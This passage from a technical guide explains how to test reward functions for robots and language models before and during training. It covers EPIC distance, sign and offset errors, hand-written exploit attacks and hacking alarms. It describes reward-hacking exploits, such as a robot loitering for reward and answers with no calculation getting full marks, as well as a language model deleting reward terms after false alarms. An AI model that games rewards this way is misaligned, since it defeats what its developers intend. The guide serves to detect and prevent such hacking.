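For the polite robot, a developer can pick three frames in which it waits for someone and three in which it cuts in front of someone, then run all six through the program. The good frames should get higher numbers if the program computes a reward, and lower numbers if it computes a planner's cost. If the scores had nothing to do with politeness, all three good frames would still score better than all three bad ones one time in 20. With five of each, the chance falls to one in 252.

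The developer should compare the reward values that reach the optimiser after all conversions. Testing only the feedback model's raw output would miss a reversal in later code, such as the bug that made GPT-2 write explicit text.

The second half of the test scores the frames again with a negated description, such as "a robot that is not waiting politely". The ranking of the frames should reverse. If it stays the same, the model is not handling the negation, as happened with the reward models in Montezuma's Revenge. The original description may still work, but any instruction that relies on "not" or "without" needs rewording.

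Rocamonde and colleagues labelled a larger set of frames for their humanoid, taken from policies saved throughout a training run. One author marked whether each frame showed the goal. The frames include the awkward poses of a half-trained robot, which expert demonstrations lack.

### EPIC distance

Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) condenses such a test into one number. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed it to compare two reward functions without training a policy:

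D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two rewards over a chosen set of transitions, or steps from one state to the next.

| Second reward | ρ | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the first | 1 | 0 |
| Uncorrelated with it | 0 | 0.71 |
| The same with its sign reversed | −1 | 1 |

Before computing the correlation, EPIC removes any potential-based shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

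R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E is an average over random states S and S′ and random actions A. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) to the reward for entering s′ and subtracts Φ(s′) from every reward for leaving it, so the first term in the average cancels the addition. The second does the same for Φ(s), and the last removes constants.

A CLIP reward depends only on the state the agent reaches. Rocamonde and colleagues show that this first stage then merely subtracts the average reward. If the other reward is a human label of 1 for good states and 0 for bad ones, the correlation is

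ρ = (σ of the labels / σ of the scores) × (mean score of good states − mean score of bad states)

where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the three good frames score 0.26, 0.27 and 0.28, and the three bad ones 0.23, 0.24 and 0.25.

| Version of the score | Mean, good frames | Mean, bad frames | EPIC distance from the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Minus 1 | −0.73 | −0.76 | 0.25 |
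| Times 50 | 13.5 | 12 | 0.25 |
| Sign reversed | −0.27 | −0.24 | 0.97 |
| 0 for every frame | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

The distance reveals the reversed sign but does not change with the offset or the scale. It is undefined if every score is the same.

Gleave and colleagues intended EPIC to ignore a constant added to every reward. They assume that episodes never end, so a constant cannot change the best policy, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) also treats such shifts as preserving it. But many robot tasks do end. In the earlier example of an agent that could loiter or crash, the versions with +0.25 and −0.75 per step have an EPIC distance of 0, yet the agent never finishes under the first and crashes at once under the second. Adding a "finished" state with a reward of 0 to the test set makes the difference visible, because the offset then applies to only some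 of the transitions.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much return an optimal policy for the wrong reward can lose, provided the test transitions cover those the policies use. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) considers all pairs of policies and finds that EPIC does not limit the worst-case loss as the paper defines it. STARC distances do limit this loss, but computing them requires knowing how actions change the environment. Like EPIC, they treat rewards that differ only by shaping as equivalent, so they also miss a constant offset.

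*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's first stage can evaluate a learned reward on transitions unlike those it was trained on, where its values are inaccurate. For example, a model that scores video might have to rate a robot that appears on the other side of the building from one frame to the next, a problem that scoring single images avoids.

### Offsets, scales and whole trajectories

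A wrong offset does harm by adding up over an episode, so a developer has to look at whole episodes to find it. The developer can write out some trajectories by hand, including the intended one and several that an agent might exploit, then compute the full return of each using the real discount factor and rules for ending an episode.

The reward that a language model might write for the door robot was

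reward = 1.0 × [reached the door] − 0.01 × distance to the door + 0.05 × [standing still near a person]

Suppose the door is 10 metres away, the robot moves 1 metre per step and γ is 0.99.

| Trajectory | Return |
|---|---|
| Intended: go halfway, wait three steps for someone to pass, go on to the door | 0.45 |
| Cut in front of the person without waiting | 0.48 |
| Stop beside a receptionist 1 metre from the door and stay forever | **3.22** |
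| Fall down the stairs at the first step, which ends the episode | −0.10 |

Every term in this formula has the correct sign, but the robot gets about seven times as much reward for loitering beside the receptionist as for the intended behaviour, and slightly more for being rude than for waiting. The weight on standing still would have to be above about 0.059 to make waiting the better option and below 0.02 to prevent loitering, so no weight solves both problems. A single reward of at least 0.18, given after the person has passed, would solve both.

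The trajectories should all start in the same state. Gleave and colleagues show that if starting states vary, shaping can make the correlation between two rewards' returns take almost any value.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) include a similar comparison among eight checks for reward and cost functions. If people agree that one trajectory is better than another, the function should rank it higher. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, and most of the reward functions they tested failed this check. At least 13 of the publications used shaping rewards. One example is a penalty for changing lanes, which could discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

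Another of their checks helps find scale errors by calculating how much risk the reward would accept. Suppose a robot receives 1 for reaching the door, −10 for hitting someone and 0 for staying put. If the collision probability is p, the expected reward for setting off is (1 − p) − 10p, which is positive whenever p is below 1/11. The robot would set off even with a 1 in 12 chance of hitting someone. An owner can reject that level of risk without understanding reward weights.

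### Looking for false positives before training

Hand-built exploits can also reveal false positives, but only if the developer films or renders them and has the real model score them. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, ran this kind of test on the reward for a language model that reasons in Greek. The reward had five terms, which checked, among other things, whether the answer was correct, whether it appeared on the requested line and whether the model reasoned in the right language.

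Before training, the researchers wrote 28 attacks to test the draft reward. Some were fluent Greek with no calculation, others listed many numbers in the hope that one was right, and others hid English text in blocks of code. The tests caught three exploits. In one, fluent text with no calculation got full marks, so the researchers made several reward terms depend on the text containing an intermediate result. They wanted to find such faults early because once a policy has learned an exploit, correcting the reward code does not remove it from the policy's weights.

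Their reward used fixed rules rather than a judge model, so each attack had only one result. A VLM may reject an exploit from one camera angle and accept it from another, so developers need to try several versions of each exploit. A hand-written list also can't include exploits that nobody has thought of.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward to show how a test can miss an exploit. In their task, a point must travel around a wall to a goal. The "Mirage" reward matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The table compares Mirage with a reward learned from pairwise preferences. A return closer to 0 is better.

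| Reward | EPIC distance, random behaviour | EPIC distance, expert behaviour | EPIC distance, mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looks like the better reward when tested only on random behaviour or only on expert behaviour. Random behaviour rarely gets around the wall, and the expert has no reason to visit the remote spot. The mixed data included visits to the spot because the expert actions got around the wall and the random ones strayed from the goal. A labelled test set for a VLM should likewise include behaviour that makes some progress and then goes wrong.

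### Inputs that never arrive

Kirouane and Petrocheilos's reward function included a term that rewarded the model for obeying an instruction such as "reason in English". In a pilot run, the field containing the instruction never reached the reward function, so the term scored 0 and training continued without an error. None of the 28 attacks could reveal this fault, because each attack supplied the reward function with all its inputs.

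The training program now does not start if the data for that experiment contain no examples with an instruction. After training, it checks that such examples reached the reward function. The same checks would suit a VLM reward, where a blank camera frame or an empty prompt could produce a constant reward that looks normal.

The term worked in the main experiment. The model followed instructions to reason in English 53.9% of the time, compared with 45.9% when trained without the term. If the field had been missing again, the two versions would probably have performed about the same, and the researchers might have concluded that rewarding instruction-following had no effect.

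Another silent fault in the study was that the evaluation software switched off the model's reasoning by default, and the share of answers missing the requested line was measured at 1.1% instead of the known 24%. The researchers noticed only because they had remeasured the old model alongside the new ones. They also found that their answer parser removed commas, so the Greek decimal "3,5" became 35. A parser like that would turn a VLM's rating of "0,8" into 8, a scale error that a test with English-style numbers would miss.

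### Logs and control runs

During training, the program should separately log the model's raw output, the semantic term after conversion, the task reward and the length of each episode, because different faults produce different patterns in these logs.

| Pattern | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The semantic term never changes | Missing input |
| The semantic term rises while the model's rating of the behaviour falls | Reversed sign |
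| Episodes get longer and task success falls | Positive offset |
| Episodes get shorter and task success falls | Negative offset |
| The semantic term grows although behaviour stays the same | Changing scale, for example after a preference model retrains |
| The model's rating rises but task success does not | False positives |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos stored every answer generated in training with its score on each term, so they could trace a suspicious average back to the text that produced it.

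Task success has to be measured by something other than the semantic model, such as a sensor on the door. In one of Yao and colleagues' experiments, a VLM answered questions about charts for a reward that checked only the form of the answer. The reward rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. For tasks without a simple measure of accuracy, a separate VLM can judge the results, as in their other experiments. But a second model can make the same mistakes as the first, so a physical measurement is better where one exists.

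A control run with λ = 0 shows what the agent would have learned without the semantic term. Everything else, including the number of steps, should stay the same. The robot arm reached 28% success with an uncorrected similarity score and 37% with the task reward alone. Without the control, the 28% might have looked like modest progress.

An improvement over the λ = 0 run might come from the scores' offset rather than their meaning, as when a constant reward for staying on the road trained a fairly good driver. A second control can assign the same scores to states at random, which preserves their average and spread. Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran a version of this with purely random rewards. The share of answers missing the requested line fell from 24.1% to 2.5% with the real reward, but only to 22.1% with the random one. They had decided beforehand to withdraw any result that the random reward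 matched.

One run of each kind is seldom enough. When the same researchers fine-tuned a model three times, changing only the random seed, it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. To detect a difference Δ reliably when runs have a standard deviation of σ, each condition needs about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

runs. With their σ of 4.4 points, that means about 11 runs for a difference of 6.3 points and 40 for a difference of 3.2. This accepts a 5% chance of a false finding and a 10% chance of missing a real difference. Reinforcement learning for robots can vary even more between runs.

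### False alarms

Automatic checks can also raise false alarms. Wang and colleagues, studying rewards written by language models, used a rule that flagged high reward with low success, and it wrongly flagged healthy running robots.

The rule may also have done harm in KeyCorridor, one of the grid worlds, where average success rose from 71% to 100% when the researchers removed it. A low success rate early in training may simply mean that the agent is still learning. But this comparison used only three runs per condition, too few to rule out chance. In the same test, removing a different rule, which checked for stalled progress, appeared to cut success from 71% to 18%. That rule needed more than 1,000 episodes of data and the runs had only 500, so it had never been active and the drop came from chance differences between runs.

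Wang and colleagues found no threshold that suited both tasks they examined. As they raised the reward level needed to trigger the hacking alarm from 0.3 to 1.0, success rose from 80% to 99% in DoorKey-8×8 but fell from 74% to 48% in KeyCorridor. These averages come from at most five runs each and vary widely. Longer trials seemed to help in KeyCorridor, where all three runs with 800 episodes of observation led to complete success.

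Developers can test an alarm as they test a reward, on a run they know is healthy and on one they have deliberately broken. The stalled-progress rule would have failed the test on the broken run immediately. Alerting a person to check the run is also safer than triggering an automatic rewrite, since the language model in this study responded to false alarms by deleting useful terms.

### When there is no outcome to measure

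Some tasks have no sensor or test that can define success. Gleave and colleagues note that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing reward models trained by different methods and trusting the largest group that agrees. Agreement is weaker evidence for VLMs because they often learn from similar images and text and may make the same mistakes. The labelled-state test still works, but it measures agreement with the person who labelled the states. If the building's owner cares about noise and nobody labelled for it, the reward can pass every check and still let the robot disturb a meeting with its noise.

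Watching videos can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure. Rocamonde and colleagues had no true reward for their humanoid, so they wrote down criteria for each pose, which makes such judgements easier to repeat. Kneeling required both knees on the floor, and crossed arms did not count if the hands only touched. A stronger review would use two raters instead of one, mix in videos from the λ = 0 run and not tell the raters which run each video came from. It would also use a different camera from the one that supplies the VLM, in case the agent has learned behaviour with faults that the VLM's camera doesn't show.

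Even a careful review covers only what happened in the videos. If 100 randomly chosen episodes show no fault, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. An agent can also behave well when its learned reward is wrong. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer C to B. It still goes to A, so every video looks right. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three.

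Knox, Allievi and colleagues warn against adjusting a reward until the agent's behaviour looks right, because the changes can have unexamined consequences. They recommend using observations of that behaviour to measure the intended outcome better, or to tune a shaping term kept separate from the task reward.
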